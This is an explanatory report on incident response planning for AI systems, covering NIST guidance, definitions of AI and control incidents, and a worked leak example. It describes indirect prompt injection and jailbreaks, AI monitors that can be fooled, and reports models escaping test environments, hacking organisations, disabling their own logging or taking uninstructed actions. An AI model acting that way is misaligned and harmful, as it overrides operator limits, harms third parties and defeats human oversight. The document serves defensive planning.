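# Incident response planning for AI systems: scope, roles and the lag behind new attacks

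## What is incident response, and what counts as an AI incident?

Incident response is the work an organisation does when somebody attacks its computer systems or when those systems do harm. Responders find out what happened, stop it, repair the damage and tell the people who need to know. Organisations have done this for ordinary software for decades. More recently, they have let customers use AI systems and given those systems access to e-mail, files and payments. Responders now also have to handle systems that follow instructions in plain language and can go wrong even when nobody has broken in.

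An incident response plan is a standing document in which an organisation decides beforehand, as far as it can, which systems the plan covers, who makes decisions, what staff monitor, when to escalate a problem, how to stop the harm and whom to tell. The usual American reference is SP 800-61, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), calls the plan a "roadmap" for building an organisation's ability to respond.

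A playbook is narrower than a plan, giving step-by-step instructions for one type of incident or one kind of cooperation between organisations. People should be able to follow it when they are tired and under pressure. If a shop's AI assistant starts revealing customers' addresses at three in the morning, staff can check the plan for who may switch it off, then follow the data-leak playbook to switch it off, save the logs and work out which customers to warn. Nelson and colleagues recommend that management use a separate policy to grant the authority to shut systems down and to set shared definitions of "event" and "incident". They concede that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation, and suggest starting with the most common incidents and the few procedures that staff may need in an emergency.

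A security operations centre (SOC) usually does the monitoring. Its analysts review alerts and logs from the organisation's systems, often around the clock, discard false alarms and pass anything that looks real to an incident response team. That team confirms that an incident has happened, collects evidence, decides what to tackle first, limits the damage, looks for the root cause and restores normal operation. A small firm may employ neither group. It can hire a contractor to provide a SOC, or call on its cloud provider's response team for incidents in the provider's cloud.

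Most of what a security operations center (SOC) sees never becomes an incident. The NIST guide defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power cut qualifies. If an adverse event concerns cybersecurity, someone examines it further before deciding whether an incident has occurred. That decision is fairly easy for a stolen password or a ransomware attack, but it can be hard for an AI system, mostly because people disagree about what "incident" covers.

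### From four phases to six functions

Until 2025, the NIST guide described incident response as a cycle of four phases. In preparation, a team writes its plan, trains its people and sets up its tools. In detection and analysis, it notices that something is wrong and works out what. In containment, eradication and recovery, it stops the incident from spreading, removes the cause and restores the affected systems. In the last phase, it reviews what happened and uses the lessons in the next round of preparation.

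NIST's circular model of incident response suited the time when it was created. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents were then relatively rare and narrow, and a team could usually resolve one in a day or two. A separate group of specialists could handle response as a separate activity. Incidents now happen often and do far more damage, and recovery can take weeks or months. If a team waits until the closing meeting to share its lessons, they may go unused for months.

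Revision 3 replaces the circle with six functions, which it borrows from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk:

- **Govern:** set the organisation's strategy, expectations and policy for security risk.
- **Identify:** understand what the current risks are.
- **Protect:** put safeguards in place.
- **Detect:** find and analyse possible attacks and compromises.
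- **Respond:** act on an incident once someone has detected it.
- **Recover:** restore the systems and operations that the incident affected.

Governing, identifying and protecting go on all the time, whether or not anything is wrong. Incident response itself consists of detecting, responding and recovering. The guide also matches the old phases to the new functions, and it lists Improvement, a category within Identify, under every old phase.

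| Older phase | Where it sits in revision 3 |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify (including Improvement), Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Improvement |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Improvement |
| Post-incident activity | Improvement |

Responders now review what they have learned throughout an incident, not only at the end. If they learn on the first day how an intruder moves around, they should pass it on that day.

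The older cycle is still in use, partly because Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever model suits them best. At a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, for which NIST (2026) published the speakers' abstracts, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services still described SP 800-61 by its four phases and called them proven. Saul, who runs the company's incident response team for customers, argued that each phase needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent, and that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their plans. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry body, instead aligned its framework for AI incidents with the new version, revision 3.

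### Models, agents and attacks made of text

A model is a program that developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. A language model takes in and produces text. When it fails, there is usually no faulty line of code for a responder to correct.

Many products add document retrieval, in which other software searches a store of manuals, e-mails or web pages before the model answers and adds the best matches to the model's input. An agent combines at least one model with software that gives the model tools, so that the system can take in information and also carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. For example, an assistant that looks up a customer's account, pays a refund and writes to the customer is an agent, while one that only drafts the refund letter for a clerk is barely an agent.

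A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as text, and current designs can't reliably separate instructions from other content. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text is in a document, web page or message that the model reads, so the attacker may never access the system directly. A jailbreak is input, usually from the user, that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. Neither attack requires malicious code or a stolen password, and either may look like ordinary text in the logs.

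### Target, tool and source

In the broad sense, an AI incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system, or in which the system fails or acts in a way that causes harm or an imminent risk of harm. AI can play three roles. It can be the target, as when an attacker injects instructions, corrupts the training data or steals the model. It can be a tool that an attacker uses against someone else, for instance to write convincing phishing e-mails. Or it can be the source of the harm without any attacker, as when an agent deletes a database without being asked to.

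People at NIST have been trying to classify these cases, but they have not all done it the same way. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of slides for the May workshop, listed AI as victim or target, as deceiver and as "force-multiplier". Attackers and defenders may both use AI in the last two roles. Defenders also set up decoy systems to fool intruders, and a force-multiplier might run an attacker's campaign or help a defender spot one. The list has no obvious place for an AI system that does damage by itself, which is understandable because Nelson was asking what to change in a guide for people who handle cybersecurity incidents.

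*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented the same day, instead divides incidents into two groups. In the first, AI is the "object" of attacks such as prompt injection, model theft and data poisoning. In the second, AI is the "subject", and the use or failure of a system causes harm. The second group includes a criminal getting a model's help with a bioweapon, a model making things up, a model encouraging a user's delusions, and a model gaming its goal by satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

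A third scheme at the workshop sorted incidents by intent. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for the US intelligence agencies, classed backdoors and data poisoning as intentional, and user error, discrimination and data drift as unintentional. Data drift occurs when the inputs a system receives in use come to differ from its training data. Few SOCs would see discrimination as their job, but a lender whose model discriminates against applicants has an AI incident by almost any broad definition.

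Grouping misuse with malfunction is more useful for counting harms than for writing a response plan. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write phishing e-mails, the firm that receives them has a phishing incident and will handle it much as it would have before. The chatbot's provider, the company that supplies it, has to close the fraudster's account. But if the firm's own AI agent deletes a database, the firm must stop and examine a system that it chose to run. A deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system, therefore plans mainly for AI as target and AI as source, which are the focus here. Nelson left open what guidance would suit incidents in which only the attacker uses AI.

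NIST has since taken a broad view of AI incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the report from the May meeting, counts both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. More than 400 people attended the meeting, and the tasks they gave NIST included another update of SP 800-61.

### What the official definitions cover

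The "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence", which federal agencies are now to write instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term on 29 September 2026. The order changes only the name. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that it defines SI by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. An "SI agent" in a federal document may therefore be a bot that answers questions about parcels, whereas AI companies mostly use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's.

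The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). In early December Giella was still giving the borrowed definition, and found both terms on several departments' websites. The slides from the May workshop refer to "AI incidents", but the November bulletin about the same event uses "SI incidents" throughout. The two abbreviations are interchangeable for incident response.

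Two definitions matter most. The older one comes from the JCDC playbook, a guide to sharing information about AI incidents that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published in January 2025. NIST staff have adopted it as their working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. It covers an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, "without lawful authority", confidentiality (only the right people can see the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or system) or availability (people can use the data or system when they need it). These properties may belong to the AI system, to another system that it enables or creates, or to information stored on either. The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes, for example, a search under warrant or a mock attack ordered by the system's owner.

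The JCDC definition closely follows the first half of the general definition of a cybersecurity incident in US federal law, which SP 800-61 also uses. It leaves out the second half, and this omission matters for AI systems. The second half covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies and acceptable use policies. An employee who breaks the company's data rules without endangering any data could cause an incident under that half alone.

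The newer definition comes from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or keep humans in charge. Those limits may be explicit or implicit. The incident can happen during development, testing or everyday use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

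The October practices define a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. Under the JCDC wording, imminent jeopardy is already enough for an incident, so a team using that wording could log an incident where a team following the October practices would log a near miss.

NIST, NSA and CISA use "uninstructed" for an action that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed. By this definition, an agent that obeys a prompt injection is following instructions, even though they came from an attacker, and so is a model with a deliberately built backdoor. The agencies state this in a footnote without arguing for it, but the next footnote gives the likely reason. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident, the AI system is the source. After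 a prompt injection, responders can look for the attacker and close the way in, which cybersecurity teams already do. When no one directed the action, they have to find out why the agent took it and whether it will do so again.

With the line drawn there, the same visible behaviour can fall on either side of it. Jailbreaks are also hard to classify. A user who talks a model out of its safeguards has directed what follows, so the result does not seem to be a control incident. Raunak and Cihon list adversarial inputs as a form of attack and criminal assistance as a form of misuse, and a successful jailbreak may well be both.

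Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents can overlap. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without being asked to has caused both. But an agent can also breach its limits without harming anyone's data. NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders and making unapproved payments. And a cybersecurity incident need not involve any action by an agent, as when a thief copies a model's files.

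### One leak, two explanations

Suppose a mail-order company uses an AI assistant that reads incoming messages and company documents, looks up customer records and sends emails. The company has told it to show customers only their own data, but a clerk discovers that it has sent forty customers' records to a stranger.

Suppose first that the stranger had planted a document containing instructions, and the assistant came across it while handling someone else's question. This is indirect prompt injection, and it fits the JCDC definition because the stranger breached the confidentiality of the records without lawful authority. The definition would still apply if a strict reader excluded the records because they sat in an ordinary database, which the assistant consulted but did not "enable". The stranger also tampered with how the assistant worked, which compromised the integrity of the AI system.

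This case is not a control incident, although the assistant broke its operator's rule, because an adversarial source directed the action. The agencies say such actions are not treated as the "primary cause" of a control incident, which seems to leave room for mixed cases. If the assistant had then switched off its own logging, and nothing in the planted document had called for that, the extra step would look uninstructed.

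In a version of this example without an attacker, the stranger is a customer who asks why a parcel is late. While looking for an explanation, the assistant pulls up forty other deliveries on the same route and pastes the records into its reply. Nobody told it to do that, and it crossed an explicit limit. This is a control incident if forty people's addresses count as "significant". The agencies expect severity to vary and list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each organisation must decide for itself what counts as significant.

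Taken literally, the JCDC definition probably covers this second leak, because the records are out, nobody with authority approved their release, and the definition doesn't mention an attacker. But Raunak and Cihon summarise the category as "adversarial compromise", and there was no adversary. Their other category, in its short description, is for harm "aside from compromise of security properties", and confidentiality is a security property. An accidental leak therefore fits neither heading, though it would fit the fuller working definition of the second category, which is harm that the malfunction of an AI system caused. The slides were meant to sketch a problem, so it would be unfair to read them like a statute, but a company that copied the headings into its plan would leave accidental leaks out. The general federal definition does cover the leak, because the assistant violated the company's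 security policy.

If a filter on outgoing mail stops the reply before it leaves, the company has had a near miss under the October practices, provided it counts the filter as the control that held. Under the JCDC wording, it may still have had an incident, because the records were in imminent danger.

The clerk who found the forty records doesn't yet know which kind of leak this is, because the first evidence is the same e-mail whether or not someone planted a document. To find out, someone has to recover everything the assistant read before it wrote the e-mail. The company will want to stop the assistant well before that work is finished.

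## What should the plan contain, and who does what?

To stop the assistant, the mail-order company has to know what the assistant can access and which member of staff is allowed to cut it off. Those facts are hard to gather during an incident, especially at night. The assistant may read documents that one department manages, open the customer database with a key that a former employee set up, and send every question to another company's model. Much of an incident response plan is a record of such facts, which staff write down before an incident.

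Saul (2026), the Amazon Web Services manager, ended the workshop slides by saying that teams that respond well "did the governance work when it was boring" and aren't faster than the rest. That is a practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, but examples of teams that hadn't done this work are easy to find. *The US agency that defends federal networks did not have its own* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that a contractor had left government passwords and keys in the open on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. CISA had no playbook of its own for this and wrote one while it was still dealing with the leak, although it had published the JCDC playbook for other organizations' incidents eighteen months earlier.

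### What goes into the plan

A plan first defines which systems it covers. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, an undated template for public agencies to adapt, covers every AI system deployed by an agency's staff, its contractors or anyone else acting for it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers only language models, systems that retrieve documents for them, and agents. An old statistical model that scores insurance claims would fall under the San José template but probably not the Coalition's framework. Suppliers also add AI features to software that a company already owns, so a list that staff made at the time of purchase may be incomplete.

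The cover of the coalition's framework is dated 27 October 2025, but a line inside dates the governing board's approval to 27 October 2026. The later date is almost certainly an error, because the file was online by March 2026 and Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, a column of 19 October 2026, described the framework as having come out "last fall".

After the scope comes an inventory. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for a complete list of the models in use, with the owner, data, risks and importance of each, and for lists of datasets, prompts and the outside software that a system depends on. Saul adds the accounts and keys with which one piece of software identifies itself to another (security staff call these non-human identities) and a map of where data enters and leaves. For the mail-order assistant, the inventory could be as short as this:

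| Item | Entry | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and version, rented from a provider | IT manager |
| Instructions | Current text and all earlier versions | Head of customer service |
| Data sources | Incoming mail, company documents, customer database | One named person for each |
| Tools | Customer lookup, outgoing e-mail | IT manager |
| Accounts and keys | Database key, mailbox login | IT manager |
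| Ways to stop it | Remove the e-mail tool, cancel the database key, switch off the assistant | Engineer on call |

People tend to leave the owners column blank, but whom responders need depends on what caused the leak. If a stranger planted a document, they need whoever manages the document store. If the assistant looked up too much, they need the person who set the lookup tool's limits. Earlier versions of the instructions are included because a colleague may have changed a sentence last week without expecting it to matter.

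Saul also recommends that each team write down how its system fails, including how it gets worse over time, what drift looks like, and where a compromise could pass for normal behaviour. The team should then draw one decision tree for containment, starting from what they can isolate without halting the business and the consequences of doing nothing.

The next part lists the types of incident the organisation expects and sets thresholds for when somebody has to act. "A serious leak" is a poor threshold because people will interpret it differently. "Any customer's record sent to anyone else" is better because a clerk can apply it without asking.

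Each type of incident has its own playbook. The Coalition for Secure AI's playbooks each contain, in order, a description of the incident, ways to detect it, criteria for judging its severity, steps for containing and repairing the damage, and a communication plan with messages that managers have approved in advance. Advance approval saves time during an incident, because a lawyer and a press officer can spend most of a day on an apology to forty customers.

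The plan also needs contact details and set dates for someone to check that its contents are still accurate. The coalition recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident and quarterly tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a fictional incident. SANS, a security training organisation, includes a harder exercise in its self-check, asking whether the team has rehearsed for two or more severe incidents in the same week. Most plans assume that the incident commander, the person who runs the response, will have only one incident to handle.

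### Five places where things go wrong

The main text of the coalition's framework sorts incidents into five domains, each with several types and an example for every type. One from each gives the idea:

| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Somebody slips fake reviews into training data, and the model starts to favour certain products |
| Model | A competitor copies a company's chatbot by reverse engineering |
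| Deployment | An assistant discloses restricted information because of content that an attacker planted where it reads |
| Infrastructure | An intruder uses a software flaw to become an administrator of a recommendation system |
| User interaction | Criminals get a model to write flawless phishing e-mails |

The scheme helps a company find the right people quickly. Data engineers can check a training set, while a security team routinely handles intruders with administrator rights. One event can fall into two domains, though. In the first version of the mail-order leak, the attack is a deployment incident and the result is a data incident. A company could reasonably choose its playbook based on the cause and decide whom to notify based on the result.

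Accidents fit less well, because the coalition sorts incidents by route of attack and area of impact, and nearly all its examples involve an attacker. It defines data leakage, for instance, as unauthorised access to sensitive data or its removal, and gives the example of hackers reaching medical records. The assistant that pasted forty addresses into a reply about a late parcel would fit that category only on a loose reading. Under deployment, the table does list agents that take unexpected actions, with the mild example of a system that closes a curtain when its user says thanks. Anyone who borrows the table should add a second example to each row that doesn't involve an attack.

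The same framework's executive summary lists four different headings: failures of performance and robustness; security vulnerabilities; problems of ethics, fairness and bias; and misuse. The summary includes gradual loss of accuracy, which has no row among the five domains. So a manager who reads only the summary and a responder who reads only the main text could have different ideas of what their plan covers.

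### One plan or several

The official guidance is divided in the same way. The JCDC playbook excludes safety to life, fairness and ethics, while the coalition's summary includes biased decisions and harmful output. The ten key practices that the federal agencies issued in October concern agents in training and evaluation. If a lender's model turned down too many applicants from one group, the coalition's summary would cover the problem under its own heading, but the JCDC playbook would not. The federal practices would cover it only if an agent had done something that nobody instructed.

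Writers of guidance can each cover part of the subject, but the lender has to deal with all of it, and must decide whether to write one plan or two. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who chairs the data and cyber practice at Baker McKenzie, argues that a large firm with a working playbook should add a sub-procedure for AI rather than create a standalone process, because AI incidents readily overlap with security, privacy and intellectual property. Hengesbaugh would also keep the same leaders and the same way of choosing a crisis commander, so that people can rely on what they have practised. Similarly, the White House's AI Action Plan, in a passage that Raunak and Cihon put on their slides, calls for building AI response into "existing incident response doctrine" in both the public and private sectors.

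Separate plans for security and safety also have advantages, because the two kinds of incident need different people and different amounts of time. A night analyst in a security operations centre can cut off an intruder in minutes but cannot tell whether a hiring model is unfair. That takes statistics, an employment lawyer and perhaps several weeks. San José's template counts even a minor, easily remedied inconvenience as a harm. This is sensible for a city that wants to hear about problems early, but it would produce too many reports for a team that has to spot ransomware among the alerts. A laboratory that trains agents has another reason to keep the plans separate, since most security plans assume that the intruder starts outside.

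At least for most deployers, the needs of the first hour favour a single plan. If the company has two plans, the clerk with the forty records has to decide whether she is dealing with an attack or a malfunction before she knows whom to ring. One plan with one telephone number avoids this, and the playbooks behind it can still differ as much as they need to. But Hengesbaugh's argument depends on a firm having a decent plan to extend. An organisation without one may do better to start with a separate AI plan than to wait for a general one.

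### The ten federal practices

The federal key practices are the most detailed public account so far of what a plan should contain when the AI system itself may cause the incident. The agencies wrote them after a summer in which, as Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, recounts, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. The practices fall into five stages:

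| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

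The agencies were concerned with long tasks done with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, identifies unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards as especially relevant cases. Both are common in testing. For example, an evaluator testing how well a model can hack may have to disable the training or filters that would make it refuse.

#### Prepare

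The first practice has ten parts, and several are familiar security advice. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, and should let it reach the network only through a monitored gateway, ideally with a list of permitted addresses. Where possible, they should run it on machines they use once and discard, so that nothing an agent leaves behind carries over to the next run.

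Other parts apply only to agents. Operators should restrict communication between agents to the intended channels. They should also look for places where an agent could leave something behind, and for ways it could copy a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) or run a model unmonitored. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weak settings and flaws. Most companies treat a badly configured server as a weakness that an attacker may eventually find, but testers should assume that the agent under test will find it soon.

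NIST, NSA and CISA also want operators to give agents clear instructions on the scope and limits of a task. Explicit limits help to prevent incidents, and they make it much easier for a team to decide afterwards whether an event was a control incident. If the mail-order company had only assumed that its assistant wouldn't open other people's records, its staff could spend the first meeting debating whether it was allowed to.

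Two more parts resemble a small incident response plan. Operators should write a control policy that pairs defined scenarios with intended responses, and build software that enforces it automatically. They should also build ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. Before relying on any of these controls, they should test them with attacks by both people and AI systems, using AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

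The second practice concerns people and includes drills, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and a channel for outsiders to report what an agent has done to them. The channel matters because the first person to notice an escaped agent may well be a stranger whose server is behaving oddly. An evaluation team that thinks of its work as internal may never publish an address for complaints.

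The agencies also recommend working with independent outside auditors and evaluators. This is not very controversial, but the choice of auditor is. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of non-profits and private research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established incident response firms. Those firms do have more experience with break-ins, but few have much practice in working out why a model did something.

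#### Detect and respond

Two practices cover monitoring, one for watching the agents and another for checking the monitors. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there are too many records for people to review. A monitor of this kind is also a model that reads text, and it can miss things or be fooled. Johnson takes the guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone for this job, but the sentence quoted in support is about testing the controls, and it recommends using people and AI systems together.

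In the response stage, the agencies list the practice on evidence before the one on shutting activity down. Hale's summary joins the two with "then", but the agencies' own list does not, and they ask readers to consult the practices continuously throughout an incident. It would be a mistake to let an agent keep attacking a third party's server while somebody copies the logs. The shutdown practice should go with what Johnson calls "shut down policies", rules for when a model or a test has to go offline.

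#### Recover and report

The seventh practice is the only one in the recovery stage. Before restoring service, the operator has to show that the containment that failed will now hold, whereas ordinary recovery emphasizes speed. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after someone has explained the risks to them.

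OpenAI had proposed something similar for its own field a few weeks earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The paper's guidelines include a section on investigating misalignment incidents. OpenAI admits that such documents can't yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

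The last three practices cover reporting to affected parties, government and the public. The whole document is voluntary, so it doesn't require reporting or set a deadline for it.

The agencies write only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, but the NSA (2026), in a press release four days after the document's publication, urged all organisations that use such systems to adopt them. The press release also described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. The document's definition does not require an impact outside the organisation, and it is based on the operator's limits rather than the user's intent. A plan should use the document's definition, because the press release's wording would miss cases where a customer asks the assistant for something the company has forbidden and the assistant complies.

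The mail-order company has no weights to protect and doesn't train models, so it can leave out a fair amount of the plan. But it can still provide narrow access, written limits, a quick way to stop the assistant and an address for complaints, any one of which could have made the leak smaller.

### Who does what

A plan also has to connect tasks to people. Many organisations use a responsibility table with four letters. The person who is *responsible* (R) does the work. The person who is *accountable* (A) answers for the result and has the final say, so there should be exactly one for each task. People to be *consulted* (C) give their view before the decision, and people to be *informed* (I) hear about it without having a vote. The Coalition for Secure AI offers this example for AI incidents and tells readers to adapt it:

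| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | A | R | I | I |
| Investigate the technical cause | C | A and R | I | I |
| Take the model offline | A | R | C | I |
| Communicate with outsiders | C | I | A | R |
| Write the review afterwards | A | R | C | C |

Each row shows who has to be involved. Communications staff write the public statement, but the legal team is accountable for it. The engineer is both responsible and accountable for the technical investigation. This is efficient but slightly awkward, because the engineer who knows the system best often built it and so is investigating their own work.

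If the clerk finds the forty records at three in the morning and the company wants to take the model offline, then according to the table the engineer shuts it down and the commander makes the final decision. The lawyer advises first, and the communications officer is told.

The table leaves out the clerk and the head of customer service, who owns the assistant's instructions and will have to explain to customers in the morning why it stopped replying. If the clerk doesn't know the engineer's number, the response can't start. The engineer then has to reach the commander, who may be asleep or on an aeroplane, and the table names no deputy. The lawyer must be "consulted", which means before the decision. Read strictly, this prevents the engineer from acting until the lawyer answers the phone, and the assistant goes on replying to e-mails in the meantime.

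The company can keep the table but hold the consultation before any incident. The lawyer agrees then that the engineer on call may pause this assistant whenever a customer's record has gone to the wrong person, and needs only to be informed when it happens. The commander can give the same permission in advance. The coalition seems to recognize this need, since its lessons include making clear who has authority to disable a system or roll it back to an earlier version.

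The instruction "take the model offline" is also vague. The mail-order company can't do that, because the model runs on the provider's computers and serves thousands of other customers. The engineer can instead remove the e-mail tool, cancel the database key or switch off the whole assistant. Removing the tool would stop this leak and still let the assistant draft replies for clerks to send. Each action has different drawbacks, so each should have its own row.

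Pausing and restarting should also have separate rows, because a needless pause only slows service for a few hours, while a needless restart may cause the second leak. A junior engineer can therefore safely order a pause, and there is little reason to make them wait for executives at night. The executives whom the federal agencies want to involve are most useful in the decision to restart, during the day and with the facts available. A laboratory in the middle of an expensive training run may see this differently, since a pause there can cost far more.

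### What the provider and the deployer can each do

The Coalition for Secure AI divides the work between providers and "consumers", its word for deployers. Providers should make the model robust, train it to behave safely, secure the computers it runs on and build in standard safeguards. Deployers should control the prompts and the material that reaches the model, filter their application's inputs and outputs, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

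This follows roughly from what each side can see and change:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Can usually see | Requests from many customers, as far as contracts permit; changes to the model; alerts from its own safeguards | Its instructions, the documents retrieved, the tools used, complaints |
| Can change | The model, its safeguards, a customer's access | Instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, choice of provider |

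Neither the deployer nor the provider sees the whole incident. If a stranger planted a document, the mail-order company can find and remove it, but only the provider could notice that assistants at ten other shops had read something similar. If nobody planted one, the company can narrow the lookup tool, but it may never learn that the provider updated the model on Tuesday and that the new version is more likely to fetch extra records. Giving detection to deployers is therefore reasonable for a single leak but inadequate for a pattern across many customers.

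The division between providers and consumers is also unclear in places. The coalition counts developers of agents as providers and developers of applications as consumers. A firm that rents a model, builds a customer-service agent on it and sells that agent to shops is both. The shops may have no contract with the company that made the model and may not even know which company it is. After the May workshop, NIST lists the coordination and responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying, so for now they depend largely on contracts.

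The most obvious thing for a contract to settle is when the supplier must notify the customer. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*, a set of baseline measures for organisations, recommend that contracts require suppliers to report security incidents to the customer within a time that reflects the risk. That wording covers a break-in at the supplier, but for an AI system the customer should also require notice of model changes and of malfunctions that don't put data at risk, because neither usually counts as a security incident.

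The plan should also cover records. Hengesbaugh warns that prompts, outputs, session context, an agent's memory and its history of tool use can all disappear before anyone saves them. Some of these records may exist only on the provider's systems. The contract should specify how long the provider keeps them and how quickly the customer can get a copy, because the provider's lawyers may be reluctant to hand anything over once there is a dispute. It should also name a contact who answers at night and state whether the provider may suspend the customer's access without warning. A provider that detects an attack may want to cut off the account at once, which would protect other people but also shut down the shop's customer service.

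The SANS self-check covers two possibilities that few older contracts provide for. The first is that a supplier's internal test breaks into the customer's systems. SANS asks whether the plan covers whom to call, what to request and what the customer then owes its own customers. The second is that responders use a model to analyse an attack, and the model's safeguards block the evidence because it looks too much like an attack. SANS asks whether the team could switch to a model under its own control without first going through a purchasing process.

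In mergers, Hengesbaugh would also ask how a target company handles AI incidents before buying it. These questions are for firms with bargaining power. A shop that clicks "accept" on a provider's standard terms will not negotiate a night-time contact, but it can still read the terms, write what they promise into its plan, and keep its own logs and its own means of stopping the assistant.

### A plan for a small organisation

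San José's template is a good starting point because it requires little. The response team has three roles: a lead, a senior analyst and an analyst. Margin notes allow an agency to fill these with existing IT or security staff, and the lead can be whoever already looks after AI, security or privacy. Anyone, including residents, may report a problem by e-mail. The lead decides whether an incident has occurred, and the team has authority to take the steps it thinks necessary to contain it. Three response levels determine who else joins, from the system's owner up to elected officials. A twelve-person business could give the roles to its owner, its IT contractor and whoever answers complaints.

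The team should keep a bag ready with a notebook and pens, a contact list, one laptop for technical work and another for reports and e-mail. The list should be on paper in case the incident makes the electronic copy unavailable.

Before adopting the template, a small organisation should add two entries to its list of events that may activate the plan, one for attacks and one for leaks of confidential information by the AI system. The list includes falling accuracy, suspected bias, broken human oversight, a system that stops working, harm to people's livelihood, and the discovery of confidential data in a public model's training data. It doesn't cover an assistant that sends customers' records to a stranger, even though the template elsewhere gives the exposure of confidential information as an example of an AI incident and treats privacy violations as high risk. The template is also based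 on the previous edition of NIST's guide, with its cycle of phases, but this does little harm.

The definition of "near harm" needs attention too. San José counts an event only if the harm was prevented by an outside factor that nobody put in place for that purpose. If a filter on outgoing mail had caught the forty records, the event would not count, because the company installed the filter to stop such mail. The federal agencies would probably call the same event a near miss. San José's rule keeps the log short by leaving out events that a safeguard stopped. But a filter that catches forty records this week may miss them next week, and the company would want to know that it had come to depend on the filter. For a company with one assistant and few incidents, the broader rule would add almost no work.

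The template calls for a tabletop exercise at least once a year and a review at least "bi-annually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. Twice a year is the better reading because providers change their models often. The exercise can be simple. In-Q-Tel runs one in which participants spend 60 minutes role-playing decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. The shop could run a similar one with its own assistant and the forty records, and start by asking the clerk to call the number on the contact sheet.

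## How is an AI incident detected, and what evidence must be kept?

The clerk found the forty records by reading the assistant's e-mail. The mail-order company's ordinary monitoring would probably have missed the leak, because the server was running, replies were going out at the usual speed, the assistant had logged in to the database with its own valid key, and sending e-mail was one of its normal tasks. To notice the problem, somebody had to compare the e-mail's contents with its recipient.

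Standard monitoring tools look for known signs of trouble, such as a crashed program or a login from an unlikely country. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), this works for ordinary information systems because their parts stay more or less fixed, so designers can decide beforehand what counts as abnormal and what to log. An AI system, by contrast, may draw on different documents and outside services for every question. Hostile input can also be an ordinary sentence in a document that the system opened for a legitimate task. The institute warns that this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, often leaves few traces in conventional logs.

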